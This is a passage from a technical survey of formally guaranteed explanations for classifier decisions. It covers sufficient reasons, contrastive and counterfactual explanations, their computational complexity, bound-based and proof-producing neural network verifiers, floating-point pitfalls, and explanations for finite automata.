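Now suppose a user expected "no". The program works backwards from this foil to facts that would produce it, a form of reasoning called abduction. (This can be confusing, since "abductive explanation" is the other term for a sufficient reason.) The program can add an object, remove one, change an attribute or move something, and the user can set a penalty for each kind of change. It then looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that lead to the foil. In this scene, one solution is to move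 the cube 50 pixels to the left. The brown cylinder is then on the cube's right, so no rubber objects remain on the left and the answer becomes "no". Turning the brown cylinder into metal would also work, but Eiter and colleagues suggest giving a move a lower penalty than a change of material.

This is a nearest edit only among the changes the program can make. Moving the cube six pixels would have been enough to change the decision, but the program moves objects in fixed steps.

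The system answered 99.82% of the original CLEVR questions correctly, and 97.39% after Eiter and colleagues added new, harder question types. They computed explanations for a sample of 5,000 questions, taking any other answer as the foil. Most explanations needed one or two changes, and none needed more than five. The average search took 6.4 seconds, and the slowest took more than five minutes.

Explanations can also help developers find mistakes. When the system gives a wrong answer, a developer who knows the right one can use it as the foil. For example, the system reported no brown cubes in a scene that had one, and the explanation pointed to a small brown rubber cube that the object detector had got wrong.

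A more ambitious use is to flag doubtful answers when nobody knows the right one. The detector gives each label a confidence score. The program takes any different answer as the foil, but it may only change attributes whose scores are below a threshold, because all other changes carry a prohibitive penalty. If it finds an explanation, the answer depends on a label the detector was unsure of, and a person should look at the picture. If it finds none, the doubtful labels don't matter for this question. Eiter and colleagues give an example of each case. In one scene, a blurred object has no bearing on a question about another object's material, so the program raises no flag. In the other, relabeling the blurred object would change the number of green cubes, which is what the question asks for, so the program flags the answer.

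Two scenes illustrate the method but don't show how many wrong answers it would catch. It cannot catch a wrong label with a high score, or an object that the detector misses altogether, because a missing object has no label to check. The program also moves the cube only in the list of facts, where the rules then give "no". The whole system might not answer "no" to a new picture with the cube 50 pixels further left, because the detector might misread that picture.

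### Contrasts between two real cases

The explanations so far compare a case with an imaginary variant of itself, whereas Bob asked about Alice. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define a contrast between two actual cases S and S′, where S has property φ and not ψ, and S′ has ψ and not φ. The answer consists of three formulas: θ for the first case, θ′ for the second, and χ for what they share. Writing ⊨ for "guarantees", the requirements are

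S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ and S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

Under the definition, the answer is the shortest one overall that fits. If several are equally short, it is the one with the largest shared part.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1) and the refused applicant (1,0,0), this puts *income* in the shared part. The first applicant differs in having no debts (or, equally, in having a guarantor), and the second in having debts and no guarantor. This is the kind of answer Bob wanted. It is lopsided because either favorable fact was enough for approval, so refusal required both to be missing.

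A second example shows that the shortest contrast between reasons can differ from the smallest change. A simple classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. Consider a large pelican with a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that makes it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. But the shortest reason for being a seagull includes a grey wing, which is one condition, instead of a white body and webbed feet, which are two, even though this bird has no grey wing. Geibinger and colleagues therefore define the two kinds of contrast separately. They prove that the definition based on changes yields a minimum contrastive explanation when the description of the case is complete and the foil is "not P".

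Their study of iris flowers describes one of its explanations incorrectly. The program returns formulas to explain why a decision tree classed one flower as versicolor and not virginica, and these differ only in whether the petal is more than 1.65 cm wide. The accompanying text says the flower would have been classed as virginica if its petal had been longer than 4.75 cm. According to the formulas, changing only that condition would leave it classed as versicolor. The error arose in translating the formulas into English, a step that no solver checks.

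### What a counterfactual can promise

Amgoud and Cooper propose nine axioms for programs that generate counterfactuals, each stating a desirable property. They prove that no program can satisfy certain combinations of these axioms, and show that the axioms distinguish five kinds of counterfactual. Their running example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, depending on the temperature and the friend's favorite activity.

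| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The five kinds make different promises about this table.

| What the counterfactual promises | Example |
|---|---|
| Without these values, the classifier never picks this class | Unless it is hot, never the beach |
| Replacing this part of the case with anything else changes the decision | On a mild day with a climber, any other temperature rules out the mountain |
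| With these values, the classifier never picks this class | If it is hot, never the cinema |
| These new values rule out the present decision, whatever else changes | On a freezing day with a reader, "hot" rules out the cinema |
| These new values change the decision if everything else stays the same | On a freezing day with a reader, "skiing" leads to the mountain |

(Amgoud and Cooper call the last three "sufficient reasons", meaning sufficient for a different decision. Elsewhere in the field, the term refers to what guarantees the actual one.)

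One of their impossibility results is that no program can always find a part of the actual case for which every replacement changes the decision. The friend who likes reading on a freezing day shows why. Changing the temperature to mild still leads to the cinema, as does changing the activity to climbing, or changing both to a mild day and skiing, so no part of this case meets the requirement.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing programs produce the weakest kind of explanation, shown in the last row. This kind always exists, but it does not generalize. For example, someone told that skiing would have led to the mountain might try the same thing on a mild day and end up at the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper think the first two kinds suit people better when they exist, because they are shorter and cover many changes at once. They base this on earlier findings that people like concise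 explanations.

### Changes that nobody can make

The most common objection to contrastive explanations is that the smallest change needed to alter a decision may be impossible or meaningless. A model might approve a loan if the applicant were ten years younger. An image classifier might give a different answer if a few pixels changed in a way no person would notice.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that explains decision trees, including trees that serve as surrogates for other models. The tool turns each path through the tree into linear inequalities, and users can add constraints of their own to express background knowledge. They can require that a birthplace stay the same, that age not fall, or that an amount in euros keep its ratio to the same amount in dollars. In a small example, a tree assigns class 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 5 and class 1 otherwise, and the input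 is (2,2). If x₁ cannot change, ReasonX returns all the inputs that would get class 1, which are those with x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 3. The closest of these to the original input is (2,3).

Regions can reveal gaps that a single counterfactual does not show. For a 61-year-old in the Adult dataset, whose predicted income was at most $50,000, ReasonX found two ranges of capital gains that would raise the prediction. One runs from just above 5,095.5 to 5,316.5, and the other starts just above 7,055.5. Someone who knew only the nearest counterfactual, a capital gain of 5,095.51, might assume that any larger gain would also work, but 6,000 is in neither range.

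State and colleagues then trained another tree on the other half of the data. Its first range starts just above 5,119, so a person who had reached 5,100 would meet the old tree's condition but not the new one's. ReasonX can search for changes that work for both trees, but only if it has both. As State and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how a model will change.

They also concede that the nearest change may not be the easiest. A different distance measure may help, but someone has to know how hard each change is for the person concerned. Someone also has to know how the features are linked. A linear constraint can express an exchange rate, but a new job may raise someone's income and also require a car loan, and the program will account for this only if someone writes it down.

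Another problem when the base tree is a surrogate is that a suggestion that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the original model's. This is easy to check with a ReasonX function that runs the suggested input through the original model. State and colleagues compared ReasonX with DiCE, an established program for generating counterfactuals, on a model made of boosted trees. The average distance to the nearest suggestion was 0.065 for ReasonX and between 0.82 and 1.04 for DiCE, depending on how many suggestions DiCE made. But ReasonX measured its distances on a surrogate that agreed with the model on 92.1% of test cases, and it found no answer for 4% of the inputs.

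Constraints can also leave no solution, which Amgoud and Cooper note may happen when a program may change only features that a person can act on. For an applicant, it is unwelcome but useful to know that nothing they could change would have helped. An auditor may need to lift the constraints altogether, since the impossible changes can be the most revealing. For example, if changing only an applicant's recorded sex reverses a decision, that matters to an auditor even though the applicant cannot act on it. State and colleagues used ReasonX in this way to look for predictions that depended on age, race or sex, which a search limited to feasible changes would have missed. They found more such dependence in a plain decision tree than in the surrogate of the boosted model.

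For images, describing the input in better terms helps more than adding constraints. Searching for contrasts among the symbols in a scene can produce a change that makes sense to a person, such as moving a cube, whereas changing scattered pixels does not. But the explanation then depends on the symbols describing the scene correctly.

Ruling out impossible inputs affects sufficient reasons too, because of the duality. Suppose the lender only takes applications from people who have no debts or bring a guarantor. The input (1,0,0) can no longer occur, so {*no_debt*, *guarantor*} stops being a contrastive explanation for the approved applicant. That leaves only {*income*}, and the sufficient reason shrinks to {*income*} as well. This shorter explanation is correct as long as the lender enforces its rule about who may apply.

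## What a formal guarantee covers and what it costs

The lender's rule about who may apply cut the approved applicant's sufficient reason from two features to one because it left fewer inputs for the guarantee to cover. The neuron did not change. Before relying on a guarantee like this, an auditor has to find out which inputs it covers, which model it describes and what kind of program proved it.

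### Which inputs the proof covers

Write D for the set of inputs that a proof covers, called the domain of the guarantee. A set X of features is sufficient over D when

∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c.

Setting D to the whole feature space F gives the original definition, which Ignatiev and colleagues and Gomes and colleagues apply to small networks. In much of the newer work on image networks, D is instead a neighborhood of the original input, containing every input in which each feature lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of its original value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a pixel at 0.50 can take any value from 0.45 to 0.55. D can also be limited to realistic inputs, which requires a filter π that returns 1 for inputs that could occur and 0 for the rest.

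| Domain D | What a sufficient reason lets an auditor say |
|---|---|
| The whole feature space | Nobody with these values can get a different decision from this model |
| Inputs within ε of the original | Small changes to the other features cannot alter this decision |
| Inputs that π accepts | Nobody with these values can get a different decision, provided π accepts their input |

A set of features that is sufficient over one domain is also sufficient over any smaller domain inside it, so narrowing D can shorten the smallest sufficient reason but never lengthen it. If D is narrow enough, the explanation becomes empty. In the loan example, every feature is 0 or 1, so the neighborhood with ε = 0.05 contains only the applicant. The empty set is then a sufficient reason, and the guarantee holds but is useless as an explanation.

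The same thing happens with images. If no image within ε gets a different class, the reason is empty, and Boumazouza and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. The pixels in a neighborhood reason must stay fixed so that small changes to the other pixels can't flip the class. An auditor can learn a good deal from them about how fragile the decision is, but much less about why the network classified the image as a 7. Likewise, if a lender used income in dollars, a proof might cover everyone within $500 of the applicant's income but not someone who earns $5,000 less.

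### The trouble with impossible inputs

An explanation that holds over the whole feature space gives the strongest guarantee, but much of that space consists of inputs that nobody will ever submit. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that sorts small images into 0s and 1s. A set of pixels may determine the class for every image of a 0 or a 1 and still not be sufficient over the whole space, because filling the remaining pixels with part of a cat would change the tree's answer. The explanation then needs extra pixels only to exclude such images.

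The usual reply is to write the filter into the condition:

∀x ∈ F: (π(x) = 1 and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c.

For the loan, π(x) = 1 when no_debt + guarantor ≥ 1, a constraint that a person can write and an auditor can read. Nobody can write down the constraints that separate images of digits from all other images, so for digits the filter π has to be another learned model, trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. Amir and colleagues point out that detecting them can be harder than the original classification, and that in practice π only approximates the intended set of inputs.

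The model's owner can also use the filter to shorten explanations, since a stricter π tends to produce shorter ones. But the proof doesn't cover real applicants whom π wrongly rejects, so an auditor has to examine π as well as the classifier. For decisions based on forms, a few written constraints seem a good compromise, since anyone can check whether the lender enforces them. For images, the choice is between an opaque filter and a neighborhood that covers very little.

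### How hard the computation is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Finding a counterexample to a claim about a neural network is in NP because running the network is enough to check one. It is also NP-complete, which makes it as hard as SAT. Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-complete too.

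Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder. It requires deciding whether there exists a set of at most k features such that, for all inputs that agree with v on those features, the class stays the same. Even confirming a correct guess is a hard problem. This "there exists … for all" pattern puts the task at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP at the first level. Most researchers believe that the second level is strictly harder than the first.

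Amir and colleagues set out how these results depend on the model.

| Task | One weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | fast | NP-complete | second level |

If a neural network serves as the filter π, every entry in the table provably rises to the complexity level in the last column. The loan neuron's smallest reasons are easy to find, but they would no longer be if the lender used a neural network to decide which applications were realistic. Even a filter that is a single weighted sum, like the lender's rule about debts and guarantors, makes finding smallest contrastive explanations NP-complete for models of the loan neuron's type. A classifier that is already a neural network stays at the same level, because it can be merged with the filter into one larger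 network.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, with n features, guaranteeing a set within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size is still hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A minimal set, from which no feature can be removed, is easier to find because the deletion algorithm needs only one verifier call per feature, though each call can still take exponential time in the worst case. Unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong, these results rule out a method that is fast for all networks, but they don't predict how long a particular network will take.

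### Settling for a high probability

Another way to shorten explanations is to tolerate a few exceptions. A set X of features is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in X keep their values and the others vary at random. Suppose we fix only *income* for the approved applicant (1,1,1), and the four combinations of the other two features are equally likely. Three of them preserve the approval, so {*income*} is a δ-sufficient reason for δ = 0.75.

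This seemingly easier requirement breaks the deletion algorithm, which relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when features are added. With probabilities, adding a feature can make the set insufficient. For example, the refused applicant (1,0,0) has enough income but has debts and no guarantor. With no features fixed, the model refuses five of the eight possible applicants, or 62.5%. Fixing *income* at 1 lowers the chance of refusal to 25%, because good income counts in an applicant's favor.

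With δ = 0.7, the algorithm tries freeing *no_debt*, *guarantor* and *income* in that order. Freeing either of the first two lowers the probability to 50%, so the algorithm keeps both fixed. Freeing *income* leaves it at 100%, so the algorithm returns {*no_debt*, *guarantor*}. Yet fixing *no_debt* alone would have been enough, since it gives 75%. A second pass would correct this case, but in general even repeated passes can miss a smaller set, because removing two features together may meet the threshold when removing either one alone does not.

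Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat these variants as versions of one optimization problem. They cite an earlier result that finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, whose ordinary minimal reasons are quick to compute. They add a contrast with global explanations, which average over all inputs instead of explaining one. In the loan example, two random applicants with the same value for *income* get the same decision with probability 0.81, compared with 0.53 for any two random applicants. Adding a feature to a global explanation never lowers this probability, so a greedy search finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including neural networks, as long as the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

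That helps a regulator who wants to know which features drive a lender's decisions overall, but not an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. The result also describes only the recorded cases. *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for neural networks can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size, even when the dataset contains a single case and the task is therefore to explain one decision.

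### Bounds in place of exact answers

Exact verification takes so much computation that most attempts to explain larger networks use conservative approximations. The simplest is bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Gomes and colleagues illustrate it with a network of two inputs. One hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The first output neuron adds the two hidden values, and the other subtracts the second hidden value from the first. The input (0.7, 0.2) produces outputs of 1.4 and 0.4, so the network picks the first class.

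Suppose x₁ stays at 0.7 and x₂ may vary from 0.2 to 0.5. The first hidden neuron then lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding these ranges puts the first output between 1.1 and 1.7, and subtracting them puts the second between 0.4 and 1.0. The lowest value of the first output is above the highest value of the second, so the explanation can omit x₂ without a solver call.

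The computed ranges are wider than necessary because the method treats the hidden neurons as if they could vary independently. The first output is always 1.4 here, since x₂ cancels out. If x₂ could go up to 0.6, the computed ranges would be 1.0 to 1.8 and 0.4 to 1.2. These overlap, so the method couldn't prove that the first class always wins, even though it still would.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so an explanation built on it may contain unnecessary features, but its guarantee still holds.

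Gomes and colleagues use an exact solver whenever the bounds are inconclusive, so their explanations remain minimal. For a network with six layers of eight neurons, the time to explain 20 handwritten digits fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513. With four layers of eight neurons, the time rose from 1,456 seconds to 2,444, because computing the bounds took more time than it saved.

### Freeing many pixels at once

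FAME, the program by Boumazouza and colleagues that drops features in groups, uses a tighter kind of bound. For each rival class i, it computes a linear function of the input that is never below the rival's lead over the actual class c:

fᵢ(x) − f_c(x) ≤ wⁱ·x + bⁱ for every x in D,

where f stands for the network's score for a class. Because the bound is linear, the effects of separate features simply add up. The program then works as follows.

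1. Evaluate each bound at the original input v. The result βᵢ = wⁱ·v + bⁱ is normally negative, and its distance below zero is the margin over class i.
2. For every feature j, compute the cost cᵢⱼ, the most that changing j within its permitted range could raise the bound for class i.
3. Accept a batch A of features if Φ(A) ≤ 0, where Φ(A) = maxᵢ (βᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ), with the sum running over the features in A. No rival can then overtake c, even if all the features in A change together.
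4. Recompute the bounds on the assumption that only a limited number of further features vary at once. This makes them tighter, so more features may qualify. Repeat until no batch passes.
5. Test each leftover feature separately with the same kind of bound.

Choosing the largest possible batch is a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding several limits. FAME packs greedily, starting with the feature whose largest share of any margin is smallest. In an example from the paper, the margins over two rivals are 10 and 20, and freeing each of three features would use up (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%. FAME frees the third feature, then the first, which together use 5 of the first margin and 11 of the second. Freeing the second feature too would bring the first total to 12, exceeding the limit of 10, so that feature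 stays in the explanation.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a 2024 program that they regard as the best of its kind. VeriX+ uses an exact verifier called Marabou to check whether it can free half of the remaining features at once, and splits the group again if it can't. The test networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST, with ε = 0.05) or the ten most common types of traffic sign in a German dataset (GTSRB, with ε = 0.01). The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it.

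| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The paper's headline figure, a 25-fold speedup, comes from the last row. The comparison is uneven because VeriX+ proves that its 338 features are minimal, while FAME alone proves only that its 322 are sufficient. (FAME's set can still be smaller, because a minimal set is one from which no feature can be dropped, not necessarily the smallest sufficient set.) With a proof of minimality included, FAME takes 138 seconds, about a quarter less than the 185 seconds VeriX+ takes. On the fully connected digit network it saves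 hardly any time, and on the fully connected traffic-sign network its explanations are larger than those of VeriX+, despite the paper's statement that they are consistently smaller.

FAME's explanations are nonetheless close to minimal. Before the final exact check, the program runs quick searches for counterexamples that show certain features must stay. The explanation can exceed a minimal one by at most the number of features left undecided, which averaged 44 and 104 on the two digit networks and 220 on the convolutional traffic-sign network. The exact check then removed fewer than one, about nine and none of these features, respectively. An auditor who cares only whether the stated reason is sufficient can skip the check.

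The largest network in the study is a small ResNet, a design with connections that skip some layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of everyday objects. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated refinement freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The paper gives an average of 241 for the complete program, which is hard to reconcile with the 476 because the later steps can only free more pixels. With either figure, more than half of the image stays in the explanation.

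The convolutional traffic-sign network has about 4,400 weights and the ResNet about 110,000, by a rough count from their layers. The largest networks now in use have trillions, at least ten million times as many as the ResNet, and faster hardware alone won't close a gap that large.

### Smaller stand-ins and trained-in reasons

Verifying a smaller network in place of the original can save time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike and widen the output ranges to allow for the resulting error. Unlike a surrogate of the kind TREPAN builds, the merged network has output ranges that provably contain the original network's outputs, so any reason that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original also changes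 its class on that input, the feature being tested has to stay in the reason. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the program splits some neurons apart and tries again.

In a simplified example, the original network assigns class 2 to an input with three features, and fixing the third feature alone is enough to guarantee that class. Merging three hidden neurons into one gives scores from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2, and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove the guarantee. Merging only two of the neurons gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap and therefore prove that the third feature is sufficient.

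The method cut the average time per explanation from 208 seconds to 122 on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the time fell from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, still nearly three hours per image. Bassan and colleagues also ran Anchors and SIS, two popular programs that find supposedly sufficient features by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but the features it found were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images, so an auditor who accepted them as guarantees would usually be wrong. SIS did worse on all three.

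*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* avoids the search by training networks to produce reasons along with their predictions. A second output scores every feature, and the features scoring at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network processes each input again with the other features altered. It is penalized if the class changes and also if the reason includes many features. To make the reasons hold throughout a neighborhood of the input, training searches for changes to the other features that are likely to flip the class.

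This approach scales to much larger networks than proof does. A ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, learned to give reasons for its classifications of ImageNet photographs. The reasons covered 0.46% of the input on average and took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce, but the network's accuracy dropped by 4.7%. A search found no counterexample to the reasons in only 81% of the test cases, and even then the failed search doesn't prove that a reason is sufficient. Search and proof can give very different results. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur used such a search to test Anchors on MNIST, its reasons passed 97.5% of the time, whereas *Explaining, Fast and Slow* found 25% to be sufficient. The networks and settings differed, so the weaker test may not account for the whole gap, but an auditor should still ask which test produced a percentage.

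A reason that the network is trained to output could still be a useful starting point, because a verifier can check a given set of input features in a single call. But the owner has to train the network this way from the start. An auditor can't add such an output to a model already in use without changing it.

### The deployed network does its sums differently

All the proofs so far are about a network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can affect the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision with rounding downwards. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

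A neural network adds up thousands of products, often in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and software and even change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. Running the verifier with perfect precision doesn't solve this, because its bounds would still be for exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't use. They know of no verifier that gives valid guarantees when the order of operations can vary.

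In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found images that common implementations of a network classified differently from what a complete verifier had certified. They recommend modeling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks whose restricted number formats avoid floating-point errors. Szász and colleagues also see promise in fixed-point arithmetic, where one can bound the rounding error.

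The loan neuron is safe from rounding errors because it uses only small whole numbers. Sufficient reasons for larger networks may be especially vulnerable, because the deletion algorithm keeps freeing features as long as the class stays the same. That can leave the worst-case input very close to the decision boundary, where a tiny error can change the class. Requiring a minimum margin, as Chagas and colleagues do for confidence, would help with ordinary rounding. To determine how large the margin must be, however, an auditor would need to analyze the arithmetic of the actual deployment, including its number format, software and hardware.

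### Proofs that another program can check

The verifier also uses floating-point arithmetic, for speed, and is a complicated program that may contain bugs. As with SAT solvers, its counterexamples are easy to check, but checking a report that none exists requires a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) presents a way for Marabou to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

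Marabou searches by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a particular rectified linear unit is on or off. The proof is a tree that records these splits. At the end of every branch only linear constraints remain, and the proof gives a list of multipliers, one for each equation, to show that these constraints contradict each other. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the total, which the equations require to be zero, can't be zero for any permitted values. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) traces the method to the Farkas lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities.

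For the two-input network of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, the proof has a single branch. To show that x₂ could be dropped, the solver had to rule out x₁ = 1 with t = 0. Substituting these values into the network's equation x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s gives x₂ + s + 0.5 = 0. Neither x₂ nor s can be negative, so the left side is at least 0.5 and the equation has no solution. The proof therefore consists of this one equation with a multiplier of 1.

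*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that with such a proof, people need to verify only the checker, not the verifier. The obstacle is the proof's size, which grows with the number of case splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. A method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, so nobody expects one soon.

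To check a minimal sufficient reason, an auditor would need one proof that the final set of features is sufficient, and one counterexample for each feature showing that it can't be dropped. The auditor wouldn't need a proof for every step of the deletion algorithm. For the average traffic-sign explanation, which has 322 features, that means one proof and 322 altered images. The auditor can run the images through the deployed system, so this part of the check accounts for rounding errors. The proof of sufficiency applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic, even if a second program has checked the proof.

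## Accept or reject decisions on sequences

Many decisions are about inputs of any length, such as a DNA sample, a packet of internet traffic or a customer's payment history, rather than a fixed number of pixels or form fields. The simplest machine for such inputs is the finite automaton. Explaining its decisions takes far less computation than explaining a neural network's, so one option is to build an automaton that imitates the network and explain the automaton instead.

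### Words, states and streams

A word is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. A finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one symbol at a time. It begins in a start state, and each symbol moves it along a transition to another state or back to the same one. It accepts the word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends, and otherwise rejects it. In a deterministic automaton, each pair of current state and next symbol allows at most one transition. A stream has no last symbol, so there is no state at the end to check.

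A small example is an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd". Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations need no new definition if each position in a word counts as a feature. But an automaton's size is a poor guide to the length of its reasons. In the odd-or-even automaton, changing any single character reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason for a 100-character word contains all 100 characters. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the opposite case. A deterministic automaton that accepts words whose 20th character from the end is an *a* needs at least 2²⁰ (over a million) states, but that one character always determines the decision.

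### Why a trace is not a reason

Tracing a word's path through an automaton's states does not fully explain the result, although people often treat automata as self-explanatory because anyone can do it. Cuartas Granada and colleagues show this with an automaton that accepts the word *bbbbb*. The first *b* leads from state 0 to state 2, and the second leads to state 5, which is accepting. The automaton stays there for the other three. Someone who reads this trace will conclude that the first two characters secured the result.

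Those two characters are enough, but so is the *b* in position 3 alone, because this automaton accepts every five-character word with a *b* there. The trace cannot show this because it records only what happened to one word, while a sufficient reason applies to every word that shares certain characters with it.

### The word *accc*

The main example in the same paper is an automaton over the letters a to z that accepts four kinds of word:

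- *abc* followed by one or more *d*s
- *ab*, then any letter from c to z, then one or more *e*s
- *b*, then one or more *c*s, then *da*
- *b* followed by one or more *c*s

It rejects *accc*. To explain why, we can fix some letters and let the others vary. Suppose for now that each free position, marked "?" in the table, can hold any single letter, so the word keeps its length. The table shows the results.

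| Positions held fixed | Pattern | An accepted word that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ac?? | none |
| 1 and 4 | a??c | none |
| 1 and 3 | a?c? | *abcd* |
| 2, 3 and 4 | ?ccc | *bccc* |

An accepted word that starts with *a* must have *b* as its second letter, so {1,2} guarantees rejection. An accepted four-letter word that starts with *a* must also end in *d* or *e*, so {1,4} guarantees it too. These are the only two sufficient reasons. The last two rows give the contrastive explanations. Changing position 1 can produce *bccc*, and changing positions 2 and 4 together can produce *abcd*.

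The program finds all four sets by alternating between the two kinds of explanation, which hitting-set duality makes possible. It first tries changing nothing, which leaves the word rejected, and the deletion algorithm then returns the reason {1,4}. Any successful change must therefore include position 1 or position 4. Changing position 1 gets the word accepted, but changing position 4 alone does not, and this failure leads to the reason {1,2}. Any further change must include a position from each reason without using position 1, which leaves {2,4}. This change also gets the word accepted, and since no other candidates remain, both lists are complete.

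One might hope to skip all this and simply count the edits needed to reverse a decision, for which fast algorithms have existed for decades. But the number of edits says little about the reason. Suppose an automaton accepts only words with six *a*s in a row, and someone gives it twelve *b*s. Reversing the rejection takes six changes, yet the *b*s in positions 6 and 7 are enough to guarantee it, since they leave gaps of only five. (The paper's version of this example fixes the first *b* and the last one of the first half. That is a slip, because the whole second half is then free to become *a*s.)

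### Allowing insertions and deletions

Because words can also change length, Cuartas Granada and colleagues define versions in which a free position can hold any non-empty string, or any string including the empty one. For *accc*, these two versions give the same answers as the fixed-length version. The answers differ for *ceccd*, which the same automaton also rejects. If its length is fixed, the *e* in position 2 is a sufficient reason, because no accepted word has an *e* there. If a free position can hold several letters, the first *c* can become *ab* and each of the last three letters can become *e*, giving *abeeee*, which the automaton accepts. The reason must then grow to {2,3}, the letters *ec*, which never occur together in an accepted word.

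Contrastive explanations tend to shrink instead, because each change can do more. In a maze example, the word is a list of steps, and the automaton accepts it if the path reaches the exit without hitting a wall. Repairing one failed 13-step path requires changing steps 8, 11 and 13 if the number of steps must stay the same, but only step 13 if several steps can replace one.

Whether the guarantee should cover words of different lengths depends on how the words can change in practice. Mutations insert and delete letters in DNA, so a reason that assumes a fixed length could fail for a real variant. A lender's record of the last twelve monthly payments always has twelve entries, so allowing insertions would only make the reasons longer.

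### One reason is cheap, all of them may not be

To test whether some fixed characters guarantee acceptance, a program can keep a list of every state the automaton might be in. At a fixed character, it follows one transition from each state on the list, and at a free one, it follows all of them. If every state on the list is accepting at the end of the word, the guarantee holds. With m states, an alphabet of |Σ| symbols and a word of n characters, this takes at most about |Σ|·m·n steps. The deletion algorithm runs one test per character, so the total for one sufficient reason is

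O(|Σ|·m·n²).

Doubling the length of the word roughly quadruples the work. For a neural network, a single test of this kind can take exponential time. The automaton is easier to test because it has only m states, and its current state holds all the information it keeps about the characters read so far.

The bound applies to deterministic automata. If the rule is a regular expression, the compact pattern notation used in search tools, finding even one reason can be PSPACE-hard when free positions can hold any string. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes every level of the polynomial hierarchy, so its hardest problems are at least as hard as finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network.

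Most of the experiments by Cuartas Granada and colleagues measure something more demanding, which is finding every reason and every change for a word within 600 seconds. Their tests included these three:

| Test | What the automaton recognizes | Words to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Packet inspection | 98 signatures for file-transfer traffic, combined in one automaton with 30,590 states and about 2.75 million transitions | 4 to 2,557 characters, 156 on average |
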